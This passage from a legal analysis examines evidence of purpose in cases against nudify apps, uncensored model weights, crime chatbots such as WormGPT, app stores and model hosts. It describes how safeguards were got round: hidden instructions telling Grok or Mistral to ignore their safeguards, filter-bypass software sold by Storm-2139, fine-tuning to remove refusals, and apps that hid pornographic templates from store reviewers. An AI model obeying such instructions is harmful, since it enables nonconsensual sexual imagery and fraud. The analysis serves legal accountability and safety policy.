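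Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women in pictures, and 17 showed partly or fully nude women on the home page. Two sites used phrases such as "your girlfriend" for the person in the picture, and nine could depict that person in a sexual act. The 19 automated sites charged an average of $0.31 a picture on their cheapest plans, with prices ranging from $0.06 to $1. The other site had people do the work and charged $20 a picture. Eight sites offered a free sample but blurred or watermarked it until the customer paid.

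The best lawful use that such a site can claim is making nude pictures of consenting adults, because an adult may want one of herself. Ten of the sites never mentioned consent. Three mentioned it only in their terms of service, and seven also mentioned it when checking users' ages or before users made a picture. None tried to verify it. A court would probably treat such notices much as it treats a "for tobacco use only" label on a bong. A site that refers to "your girlfriend" implies that the customer is not the person in the picture, and an operator who wanted only consenting subjects would need some way to identify them.

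Gibson and colleagues chose sites already known for undressing people, so we can't learn from their study how many nudify tools advertise less openly.

### Affiliates, resellers and freelancers

Eight of the sites paid affiliates to post tracked links, giving them a share of what new customers spent. The sites that disclosed the share paid 25% to 50%. Five sites sold access to their model so that other people could open their own nudify sites. One of them charged $299 a month for its top tier, which included a manager and a marketing plan. A supplier that gives a reseller a plan for selling nudification has taken an active step to encourage it, even if the supplier's own home page doesn't mention it.

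The affiliates' posts are harder to use, because a site can say that it never saw them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit forums about AI-made sexual images, where 1,543 of 17,386 users had mentioned at least one commercial nudify app. Most of the ten busiest promoters shared referral links to more than one app, which makes them look more like commission salespeople than employees. But unlike an ordinary fan's post, a post with a tracked link is tied to an account that the site pays. An investigator should save the link along with the text, and ask the site for its affiliate terms, payment records and any sample wording it sent out.

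ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that many users set out to publicly humiliate the woman depicted. This helps to establish the user's wrong, but it is little evidence of the seller's purpose unless the advertising appeals to that motive.

Freelancers also sell fake nude images to order. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a site where people sell small jobs, and used a language model to extract what each one offered. Of these listings, 82.8% offered features that could produce deepfakes. The figure measures only what sellers could make, since some customers will have wanted pictures of invented people or of themselves. The order messages would be better evidence of purpose, because a customer who wants pictures of a particular woman has to send the seller her photograph.

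### The San Francisco suit and the Crush AI adverts

In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites. The sites had drawn 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Chiu relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which let him seek penalties and an injunction without a victim as plaintiff. The law covers business practices that break other laws, in this case state and federal bans on deepfake pornography, on sharing intimate images without consent and on child abuse images.

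The complaint quoted one site that asked visitors to "[i]magine wasting time taking her out on dates" when they could use the site to get nude pictures of her. This is very strong evidence of purpose, because the advert presents the woman's lack of consent as the attraction. A consent clause in the site's terms of service would carry very little weight against it.

One defendant, Briver, settled in June 2025, paying $100,000 and accepting a permanent ban on running such sites. By then ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California. At the average price Gibson and colleagues found, a site would earn $100,000 from roughly 320,000 pictures, which a busy site could sell fairly quickly. Because Briver settled, no judge in that case had to decide how much the adverts proved.

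Also in June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the Crush AI nudify apps, in Hong Kong. TechSpot reports that more than 8,000 adverts for the service had appeared on Facebook and Instagram in two weeks. Meta said the company kept evading advert review after Meta removed earlier adverts, and asked the court to stop the company from advertising on Meta's platforms.

Meta's claim is about its rules for advertisers, so it doesn't have to prove that anybody used Crush AI on a photograph of a woman who hadn't agreed. The suit is still useful to people who do have to prove that. An advertiser that returns under new accounts after each removal can hardly say that it misunderstood the rules or that a junior employee wrote the adverts by mistake. Meta also holds the wording, audience and payment record of every advert, including those it has taken down. A woman suing Joy Timeline would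 want those records, and she might also ask Meta why it sold the adverts.

### Grok's "Spicy" mode

xAI is a much harder defendant than Briver. Grok does a great many things, and xAI's terms forbid nudifying real people. But when xAI released the image and video generator Grok Imagine in August 2025, one of the settings on its menu was called "Spicy", and it made the results more sexual. A journalist at The Verge who asked for Taylor Swift at a music festival and chose Spicy got a video of her undressing, without having asked for nudity.

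xAI chose to build, name and offer Grok's Spicy setting, whereas a general model's ability to draw naked bodies is a by-product of its training. Under the reasoning that the judge applied to NVIDIA's download scripts, a court could treat the setting, rather than Grok as a whole, as the product. Even so, the setting would pass the test for substantial lawful use, because sexual pictures of invented adults are generally lawful. Its name also suggests sexual content but not images of any particular person. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence that connects the setting with real people. The most useful would be the results of xAI's pre-release tests with photographs and famous names, and a record of what the company changed after the first complaints.

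The abuse around the new year of 2026 came mostly from users who asked Grok to undress women in pictures posted on X. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites an estimate that it reached 6,700 fake intimate images per hour before the feature went behind a paywall. A plaintiff can argue that the company responded to mass abuse by charging for it, and under *Grokster*, revenue can be supporting evidence of purpose. xAI can answer that paying users are easier to identify and therefore less likely to misuse the tool. The plaintiff's argument would be stronger if xAI had a working filter ready at the time and chose the paywall instead.

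The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), which answered xAI's request for an emergency order against the state's nudification ban, lists several lawsuits. Five children brought a class action alleging that Grok Imagine had turned their photographs into child abuse images. Two families in Arkansas made similar claims about their daughters, and a British member of parliament who had criticised xAI's owner, Elon Musk, sued the company over sexual images of her. Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) adds that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in November.

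The Minnesota brief also cites SpaceX's own disclosures. When SpaceX offered shares to the public in 2026, it warned investors that third parties "have in the past used" its AI for improper purposes. It has also set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses on these and other claims. These disclosures are weak evidence of purpose, though a jury might find them damning. Securities law requires companies to disclose their risks, and accounting rules require a reserve once a loss is probable and the company can estimate it. SpaceX did not say in either disclosure that it wanted the images. The disclosures are much better evidence of knowledge, which matters under laws such as California's AB 621 but carries little weight under *Cox*.

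Grok also reaches people through other companies' apps. *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found that Grok's own app refused to undress women in uploaded photographs. Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, an iPhone app that used Grok to make images, complied with the prompt "Show this person topless". Its Tokyo developer said "we had no idea" Grok could do this, tightened the moderation settings and renamed the app. Neither company had advertised undressing. The app's old name would be stronger evidence of purpose if the developer's logs showed that most customers came to undress people. xAI would have to explain why Grok made images for a customer's app that it refused to make in xAI's own.

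### Apps sold as face-swappers and photo editors

Daffalla and colleagues searched both app stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They tested the 155 that worked and let users combine any two still pictures. They gave each app four pairs of images, each with a clothed person's face and a nude body. The images were AI-generated and covered men and women with light and dark skin. All four swaps worked in 109 apps (70%). No store description mentioned nudification. The apps advertised swaps with celebrities (63 apps), swaps with friends or family (45) or general entertainment (38), and the researchers found no significant link between the uses an app advertised and whether it blocked nudity.

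The store description is almost worthless as evidence either way. The missing filter doesn't prove much more, because under *Grokster* it is not enough on its own to show purpose when a product has real lawful uses, such as swapping faces with a friend. The researchers, not the developers, supplied the nude bodies. Daffalla and colleagues conclude that American law offers few ways to restrict such apps, and want platforms and lawmakers to require filters. They are probably right about apps like these, because a rule about safeguards, like the one the European Union has agreed, applies to careless developers, whom a rule about purpose mostly misses.

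Evidence of purpose is stronger when the developer supplies the nude body or the undressing instruction. Many apps offer templates, ready-made scenes into which a user drops someone's photograph. The Tech Transparency Project found an app on Google Play, Magic AI, with a template called "AI remove clothes" and the instruction "Upload a photo of a real person". Another app, Pixnova, promoted filters that turn people into anime characters and action figures, but the first template on its home page was called "Takeoff". When the researchers gave that template a picture of a woman in a sweater, it made a video of her baring her chest.

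A template combines design and instruction, and it is hard to dismiss as evidence of purpose because somebody had to make it, name it and place it on the page. Templates with milder content are weaker evidence. A lawyer for the face-swapping app Reface described its bikini scenes as "curated creative assets intended for entertainment and parody" and said that Google had found the app compliant. By calling the scenes "curated", the lawyer conceded that people chose them, but a user might well want to put her own face in a bikini scene.

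Search terms can also be evidence of purpose. The Tech Transparency Project searched each store for seven terms, including "nudify", "undress" and "face swap", and tested the first ten results for each. Of 46 different apps in Apple's results, 18 could show a woman nude or scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. But the store decides how apps rank, and a developer may not know that its app appears in those results. Buying adverts on such terms is stronger evidence. A court counted it against Lime Group that it had bought adverts on searches for "replacement napster", and a developer that bids on "undress" has done much the same. Apple also lets developers submit a short list of search keywords that the public never sees. Only the developer and the store have records of these keywords and advert purchases. Because the stores can also match adverts to searches automatically, a claimant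 has to find out whether the developer chose the word.

### The network that hid its product from reviewers

On November 2, 2026, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains, citing research by Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) summarises how it worked. One app, Viefur, sold pet portraits. Each new copy of an app in the network sent a server the phone's language, an identifier and where the user had come from. The server's reply determined whether the app showed its ordinary version or a hidden one with dozens of pornographic templates for uploaded photographs. One apparent trigger for the hidden version was arriving through one of the network's adverts on Facebook or Instagram.

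The number of apps and adverts is less certain than the headlines suggest. 林 (2026) reports in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, on a Taiwanese news site, that Bouchaud found 444 app records by following shared website settings, but that only 27 of those apps were on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on September 11. Bouchaud also matched more than 84,000 adverts since January 2026 by features such as their wording. An operator could dispute any of these matches, so a claimant would need to tie each advert to a domain, a payment or a developer account. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the apps led back to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited.

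If an app shows pornographic templates to people who clicked an advert and pet portraits to everyone else, including Apple's reviewers, a clean store page does not protect its operator once somebody has recorded the switch. An honest developer has no reason to write code that does this. The concealment alone proves only that the operator knew the stores would object, and breaking a store's rules is not a crime. The templates the operator chose to hide are the evidence of the app's purpose. Even under the Texas law, which has a "sole intent" requirement, the pet portraits look like a sham, though the operator could point to real portrait sales if it had any.

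An investigator who downloads such an app from the store will see nothing wrong, so the test has to start from the advert. The record should include the advert, the link, the server's reply and both versions of the app, with dates. The dates matter because Apple told WIRED that, after it approved the apps, the developers changed the web content the apps loaded. Apple removed 19 apps. Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025, but Bouchaud found the adverts in 2026. 林 reports that Meta has since acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the domains and stopped 209 apps from advertising.

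### The app stores

Apple and Google review the apps in their stores, process payments, take a commission and sell adverts in search results. On July 16, 2026, Chiu sent both companies letters demanding that they remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. According to TechSpot, he accused them of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography, gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply, and threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. Most of the apps presented themselves as face-swappers. Google said it had removed all five. Apple removed three and told the developers of four others to fix their apps or have them removed.

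Before those letters, an aiding claim would have looked much like the one that failed in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, because the stores gave nudify apps the same service as other apps. The strongest evidence against the stores was that their search suggestions steered people to the apps. Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw" when the Tech Transparency Project's researchers typed "AI NS", and Google's store suggested "nudie video apps" to someone who had begun typing "nudify". But automatic suggestions resemble the recommendation systems that the Supreme Court did not treat as culpable help in *Taamneh*.

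Once a letter names an app and describes what it does, a store that keeps taking commission from that app knows about a particular customer, as Direct Sales knew about its morphine-buying doctor. California's AB 621 suits the claim better than the general law of aiding because it has a notice procedure. Under that procedure, Google's quick removals are a good defence for the five apps, but they would not protect it if it kept a later app after a notice. Removal is also a limited remedy, because the group found in a later test that apps the stores had taken down still worked on phones that already had them.

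That later test, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), produced the most quoted number in the debate, $3.9 billion. The group's earlier reports gave much smaller figures, and 9to5Mac quotes $117 million for January.

| Report in 2026 | Apps counted | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | More than 100 | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | 38 | 483 million | $122 million |
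| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

All the revenue estimates come from AppMagic, an app market analysis firm. The thirtyfold rise between April and October doesn't mean that nudification grew that much, because the group changed what it counted. In October its researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, searched 14 terms instead of seven, and tested the first 15 results instead of ten. The new terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up very popular general apps. Average revenue per app rose from about $3 million to about $29 million. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the count also includes apps that could only put a woman in a bikini or lingerie.

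The $3.9 billion is everything those apps earned worldwide, including from people who only retouched holiday photographs. Sherman describes it as revenue that Apple and Google made, but the stores keep only a commission. At the traditional rate of 15% to 30%, their share would be about $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion, again from all uses. The figure is good evidence that apps that can make fake nude images are common and profitable, and it helps to explain why Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) followed in November. It would be of little use in court, where a claimant needs the commission that a store took from one named app after learning what the app did.

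Apple tightened its rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment on the October report. The rules now expressly prohibit apps that generate intimate images without consent, and are stricter about hidden features. This slightly helps claims against developers, because one that hides a nudify tool after the change can't say that Apple's rules were unclear.

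## Evidence of purpose when the product is a set of model weights

The maker of a nudify app needs customers, so it leaves adverts, payment records and a page in an app store. Someone who uploads a fine-tune to a model host may leave none of these. Many uploaders use a pseudonym, charge nothing and never hear from the people who download the file. The weights are also weak evidence of purpose. The remaining evidence consists of the choices the uploader made while training and publishing the file, and anything they wrote to the people who wanted it.

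### Training data

Training data is usually the best evidence of purpose. An uploader can quickly rewrite a description but has to retrain the model to change what it does. A LoRA trained on pictures of one actress is useful for little besides drawing her. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures. Someone had to choose those pictures, so the uploader can't call the likeness an accident. Britain's offence on generators of child abuse images relies on this kind of evidence because it depends on what the file was "made or adapted" for.

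Uploaders often don't describe their data, but a model's page may list the datasets and the parent model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used this information to search Hugging Face for language models without safeguards. On one page, the only clue to what the model would do was a listed dataset known to contain harmful material, and the model readily answered harmful requests. The researchers checked a random 84 of the 11,598 models they had identified, and all 84 lacked safeguards.

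A list of training datasets is good evidence of what a model does, but weaker evidence of why someone made it. A team that wants software to recognise threats or scam messages has to train it on examples of them. That explanation is much more plausible for a model that classifies messages than for one that writes them.

Data that a developer merely failed to filter out is much weaker evidence of purpose. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports a class action accusing xAI of training Grok on real images of child abuse. If the images came in with a huge web crawl, they would show carelessness, but not that xAI wanted a model that could make more of them. Evidence that someone at xAI knew the images were there and left them in would be far stronger.

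### Names, tags and sample pictures

Hawkins and colleagues found that by December 2024, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular host for image models. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times. Four-fifths were LoRAs, and uploaders usually named them after the person they depicted. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women. The tag also covered people with little fame, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

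How much such a name proves depends on the law. Naming a file after a singer without her consent is nearly enough to prove a claim against the uploader under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers tools made mainly for unauthorised likenesses. The researchers found no mention of consent on any of the Hugging Face pages they examined. Under a law against sexual deepfakes, an actress's name proves much less, because many fans want non-sexual pictures of her.

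Evidence of a sexual purpose was less common. Uploaders had tagged 4,998 of the Civitai models "sexy", 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). A fan might use "sexy" for red-carpet pictures, but "nude" and "nsfw" are hard to explain innocently. Some uploaders were more explicit in their descriptions. One explained that the training pictures were "nsfw", so the results would lean that way. In a smaller set of models built on Stable Diffusion and Flux, another widely used image model, the researchers judged from names and descriptions that 2,083 depicted real people. About one in eight of these also had a sexual signal in the name, usually a reference to someone who works in pornography.

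These counts probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai's rules affected what uploaders wrote. At the time, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them. Uploaders therefore had a good reason to show only pictures of clothed people, whatever the model was for, so a gallery without sexual pictures is weak evidence of an innocent purpose. Some uploaders asked people not to make sexual images, but none described doing anything to prevent it.

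For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues made no pictures with the models, so they don't know how well the models work. An investigator should also avoid this, since making a sexual picture of the woman in question would wrong her again and might be a crime. It is safer to use the sample prompts, which uploaders often publish with each picture so that others can copy it. A prompt is also stronger evidence than the picture because it gives users instructions, as the tutorials MiniMax sponsored did.

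An uploader's other files can also help show purpose. One person had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while 1,397 of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. A single file may be the work of an admirer, but someone who has published models of hundreds of women can hardly claim to have assumed that each had agreed. Even so, they may have had no sexual purpose in making any of them.

### Tips, requests and replies

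Money is weak evidence of most uploaders' purpose. Civitai users can tip one another in a site currency called Buzz, and the celebrity models had received about $1,500 worth in total, or roughly four cents each. These tips are too small to support an inference of purpose the way the companies' revenue did in *Grokster*, but their small size doesn't show that the uploaders meant well.

Payment for a particular job is different because the customer has to describe what they want. Civitai once let users offer "bounties" of Buzz for models made to their specifications. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that some of these requests were for models of real people, including a woman with no public profile. Anyone who filled that request had been told whom the model should depict. The uploader's best defense would be that they thought the woman had made the request herself, and its wording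 would usually settle whether they did.

A comment on a model's page is evidence of its writer's purpose, so a downloader who boasts there about making a fake nude of a classmate does not show what the uploader intended. If the uploader reads the comment and does nothing, that shows only knowledge, but replying with advice on getting a more convincing result is strong evidence of purpose. Gary Fung lost his copyright case partly because he had answered forum posts with similar help for users who were infringing.

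### Why "uncensored" proves little

Anyone with a language model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that such changes are usually too small to make the person who makes them a provider under the EU AI Act. Uploaders commonly call the modified models "uncensored".

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. It also found 1,643 applications that used uncensored models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It classed 411 of these (25%) as malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or otherwise exploiting the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve good or bad ends. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and document-processing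 tools 16%.

The 25% figure is rough because a language model sorted the applications and nobody checked its work against human judgment. The study also classified the people who built applications, who are often not the people who removed the refusals. Even so, a product with plausible lawful uses in three-quarters of its known applications would easily pass the *Sony* test.

Novelists, security testers and researchers who study what a model knows all have honest reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, and they would search for "uncensored" just as a fraudster would.

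The word "uncensored" also covers models that nobody altered. Lin and colleagues applied it to any model without proper safeguards, and the most downloaded one they found was Mistral 7B, with over 19 million downloads. Mistral AI released it as a general base model without moderation, and people have built many kinds of ordinary products on it.

Describing a model as "uncensored" is better evidence of purpose when something else makes that purpose more specific. 10a Labs describes a developer who published two tools built on a general uncensored model, one named "Master Hacker" and the other "Advanced Malware Generator". Those names are strong evidence against that developer, but no evidence against the person who made the underlying model unless that person helped with the tools.

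A buyer's instructions can also be evidence of purpose. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known fine-tuner. Seventy-seven projects on GitHub used that model or Venice's service, and at least one was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Ordering a model that rarely refuses is lawful, and the presence of a WormGPT clone among the 77 projects does not show that Venice wanted the model used for fraud.

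Most of the compressed copies came from people who had not removed the refusals themselves, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. About four-fifths of one account's output was uncensored models, and its operators took requests from the public in some 3,000 discussions. Another account, belonging to a student, had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were uncensored. The comparison works like the pipe shops' sales figures under the drug paraphernalia law. The student was evidently converting models indiscriminately, while the first account was serving people who wanted uncensored models, although that doesn't show what those people wanted them for.

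### Chatbots sold for crime

WormGPT appeared on a hacking forum in 2023. Its seller had built it on GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT that would let buyers do "all sorts of illegal stuff". After journalists and security firms wrote about it, he said that the service was merely uncensored and that the criminal language had been a joke, and he closed it that August. A court would give far more weight to his advertisements than to this later explanation. Another seller advertised FraudGPT within weeks for writing scam pages and malicious code, and those advertisements are the same kind of evidence.

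Later sellers reused the WormGPT name without training their own models. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two versions and found that one ran on Grok and the other on a Mistral model, both with hidden instructions to ignore the safeguards. The name, the adverts and the hidden instructions are evidence of the sellers' purpose. xAI and Mistral supplied the same models to everyone, so the clones are not evidence of either company's purpose.

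Lin and colleagues found 32 listings for uncensored models in three underground forums, where experienced members also showed newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. Where someone shares a model can therefore be evidence of purpose. A link to Mistral 7B that would be neutral on a programming site is help with phishing when posted in reply to someone who wants to send phishing emails.

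A prosecutor who charges a seller with aiding and abetting has to show that a buyer committed a crime, even if the advert is as frank as WormGPT's. The wiretap law's advertising ban doesn't require this, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that writes scams.

Microsoft had an easier case against a group it calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 it sued in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that the group had used stolen customer keys to get into Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models and sold that access to others. The sellers also supplied software to bypass the safety filters and instructions for making harmful images, including sexual fakes of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It described a chain much like the one for lawful models, in which some members made the tools, others adapted and sold them, and customers used them. After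 the court let Microsoft seize a website, several suspected members wrote to the company's lawyers, blaming one another.

The instructions were good evidence of purpose, but Microsoft hardly needed them. Using stolen keys is unlawful whatever the purpose, and Microsoft also relied on the statute against breaking digital locks. A group that sold the same service using open weights would not have used stolen keys or broken a digital lock, so a claimant would have to rely on the instructions and adverts.

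### What victims allege against xAI and Stability AI

In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California, alleging that someone had used its image tools to turn real photographs of them into sexual images. Fortune (2026) reports that they want to represent thousands of people. Their lawyers later added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. The court has not tested any of the allegations, and neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment (*Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*).

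xAI runs Grok on its own servers. In their *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that xAI also licensed Grok to outside apps, often abroad, in order to "outsource the liability". They quote its 2023 announcement that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The announcement is weak evidence, because that version of Grok could not make pictures. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) adds a better allegation, that xAI advertised "Spicy Mode" as a benefit for subscribers after the public learned of the abuse. According to the amended complaint, one man chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. His choice is evidence of xAI's purpose only if xAI was using that reputation to attract such customers.

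Stability AI is a more difficult defendant, since it published weights that other people built into apps. The allegations against it come in three steps:

1. Stability trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset known to contain child abuse images.
2. It put stronger safeguards into version 2.0.
3. When users complained that the new version was "prude", it took those safeguards out of the next release, and nudify apps multiplied.

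The last step is the most serious because removing a working safeguard is a decision, and somebody probably wrote down the reasons, whereas a developer that never added one has only failed to act. Lieff Cabraser describes the decision as choosing growth over children's safety. Stability gave an innocent explanation when it relaxed the filter in December 2022, saying that the stricter version had also removed many ordinary pictures of people from the training data, which made the model worse at drawing people. Some users will also have wanted lawful nudes of invented adults. Internal messages about what the complaining users wanted and whether anyone raised the risk to children would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

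The published part of the case against Stability is mostly about foreseeability. The complaint alleges that the company knew its models "would foreseeably be used" to make abuse images. Foreseeability is a concept from negligence law, and it would not be enough to prove inducement. The plaintiffs have chosen laws that they hope don't require proof of inducement. One is Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child exploitation crimes sue for damages. The original complaint used it to accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing the images, which makes some sense because xAI's servers made them. Stability never had the images, so the plaintiffs will need another way to connect it with those crimes, and may have to prove its purpose after all.

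In the original complaint, the plaintiffs also accused xAI of selling a defectively designed product. If they make the same claim against Stability, it would probably be their most promising one. They could argue that a safer design was possible because Stability had already released one as version 2.0. They would still have to persuade the court that a downloadable model counts as a product, and that Stability is responsible for apps whose makers changed the model after downloading it.

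### Developers and hosts after Cox

Before *Cox*, there was a good argument that copyright law punished developers for staying involved. A developer that kept in touch with its users, for instance to fix a model that had begun reproducing protected pictures, risked losing the protection of *Sony*. One remedy would be to ask whether the developer had reasonable alternatives, such as filtering prompts and outputs, testing the model with hostile prompts before release, cutting off repeat infringers, or letting outside researchers look for faults.

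*Cox* removed most of the original problem. A developer can now keep updating its model without that risk, though vicarious liability still depends partly on how much control it keeps. But *Cox* also makes it very hard for a court to adopt the remedy, because a missing safeguard is not enough to show intent, so Congress would have to write the rule. The European Union has a similar rule for sexual deepfakes, and a plaintiff bringing a defective design claim against Stability would be asking a court to apply the idea under state law.

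Hosts stay involved with the models they carry. By late 2024 Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless found 197 models of real people built on Stable Diffusion and Flux there, compared with 1,884 on Civitai. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts against uncensored models only when users report them. Civitai was better at enforcing its stricter rules. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models meant for making child abuse images, and the researchers found no models designed for realistic pictures of children.

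In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including adults. It was under pressure from payment companies and faced new laws on deepfakes, but no court had found that it induced anything. In July, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Similarly, Hugging Face took down an account that had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored language models, but 10a Labs found that copies remained in circulation.

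If a host enforces its rules against infringement, a studio will struggle to show that the host's purpose is unlawful. Failing to enforce them shows at most that the host knew about the infringement. After *Cox*, a studio can't rely on proof that a host ignored notices about a LoRA of one of the studio's characters. The studio could treat the LoRA file itself as the product, as the judge did with NVIDIA's download scripts, and argue that the file has no substantial lawful use. But NVIDIA wrote its scripts, whereas a host only stores what somebody else made, so a court would more likely judge the host by its service as a whole. The studio would do better to look for evidence of the host's own actions. For example, a bounty programme that rewards people for making models of protected characters resembles Fung's page inviting torrents of the latest films, especially if staff chose or promoted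 the requests.

An American court may soon have to consider a model host's liability. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) lists Hugging Face as a defendant alongside the three companies in a suit over about 104,000 licensed photographs of cars. In October the other three asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late and that the outputs copy only a photographic look. None of those arguments depends on purpose. If EVOX claims that Hugging Face itself made or distributed copies, Hugging Face won't be able to rely on *Cox*.

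## Checking the defences: free speech, Section 230 and terms of use

Most evidence of a distributor's purpose is its own words, such as adverts, file names, support emails and forum replies. Its lawyers will therefore often argue first that the First Amendment protects those words, and perhaps the model too. They may then cite Section 230 and the distributor's own rules against misuse. A hobbyist may add that the model was free.

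### Promoting a crime and advocating one

The First Amendment does not protect an offer to carry out an illegal transaction. In 1973 the Supreme Court let Pittsburgh forbid a newspaper to list jobs under separate headings for men and women, because hiring by sex was illegal. The Court had no doubt that a city could also forbid adverts for narcotics or prostitutes. It relied on the same principle in *Hoffman Estates*, the drug-pipe case. A website that offers to make a fake nude of a customer's classmate therefore can't defend its advert as free speech if making the picture is illegal. An advert for a lawful product still has considerable protection, even if some customers will misuse what they buy.

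Arguing in public that people should break the law is different from offering to help them do it. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had been filmed at a rally threatening "revengeance" against the government. It held that a state may punish advocacy only if the speaker directs it "to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and it is likely to have that effect. So a developer can safely write that copyright should not exist and that everyone should copy films. If this test also covered supplying the means to break the law, it would protect nearly every distributor of an AI model, because any misuse may come months after the download.

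### The murder manual

The leading case on supplying the means of a crime through speech is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired Perry in order to get the money from the boy's medical settlement. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders.

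Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment barred the suit regardless of its intent. For the purposes of that motion, it conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and help criminals, had known and intended that some buyers would use it to plan murders for hire, and had assisted Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg* because the book did not call for imminent violence.

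The Fourth Circuit reversed. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, whereas Paladin had given detailed instructions intending to help murderers. He thought a jury could have found that intent even without the concession, from the book's contents and the way Paladin promoted it. But he added that the First Amendment would presumably bar liability if a publisher merely foresaw or knew that somebody might misuse its information. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial, so no jury decided the question.

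A later case shows how much the concession mattered. Patsy Byers, whom a young woman had shot in a Louisiana shop, sued the makers of the film *Natural Born Killers*, alleging that they intended viewers to copy its violence. A state appeals court let the claim go ahead in 1998, relying partly on *Rice*. Her side then found no evidence of that intent, and the filmmakers won.

Most AI distributors are closer to the filmmakers than to Paladin. They won't concede an unlawful purpose, and a general model has many uses besides crime. The seller of WormGPT is closer to Paladin, because he advertised his chatbot for illegal purposes and sold it to people who wanted it for them.

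### What "encourages or induces" means

*United States v. Hansen* (2023) makes it easier to defend statutes that use words like "encourage". Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 people for "adult adoptions" that he falsely said would make them American citizens. A jury convicted him of fraud and of violating a law that punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to live in the country illegally. Read literally, that law could cover a woman who tells her undocumented grandson that she hopes he will stay. The Ninth Circuit struck down the law because it threatened too much ordinary speech.

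The Supreme Court reversed, 7–2. Justice Amy Coney Barrett read "encourages or induces" in its long-standing criminal-law sense, which is soliciting or helping with a particular unlawful act while intending that it happen. The First Amendment does not protect speech with that aim, and under this narrower reading the law no longer threatened the grandmother. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that Congress had removed the language about intent from an earlier version of the law and the majority had put it back.

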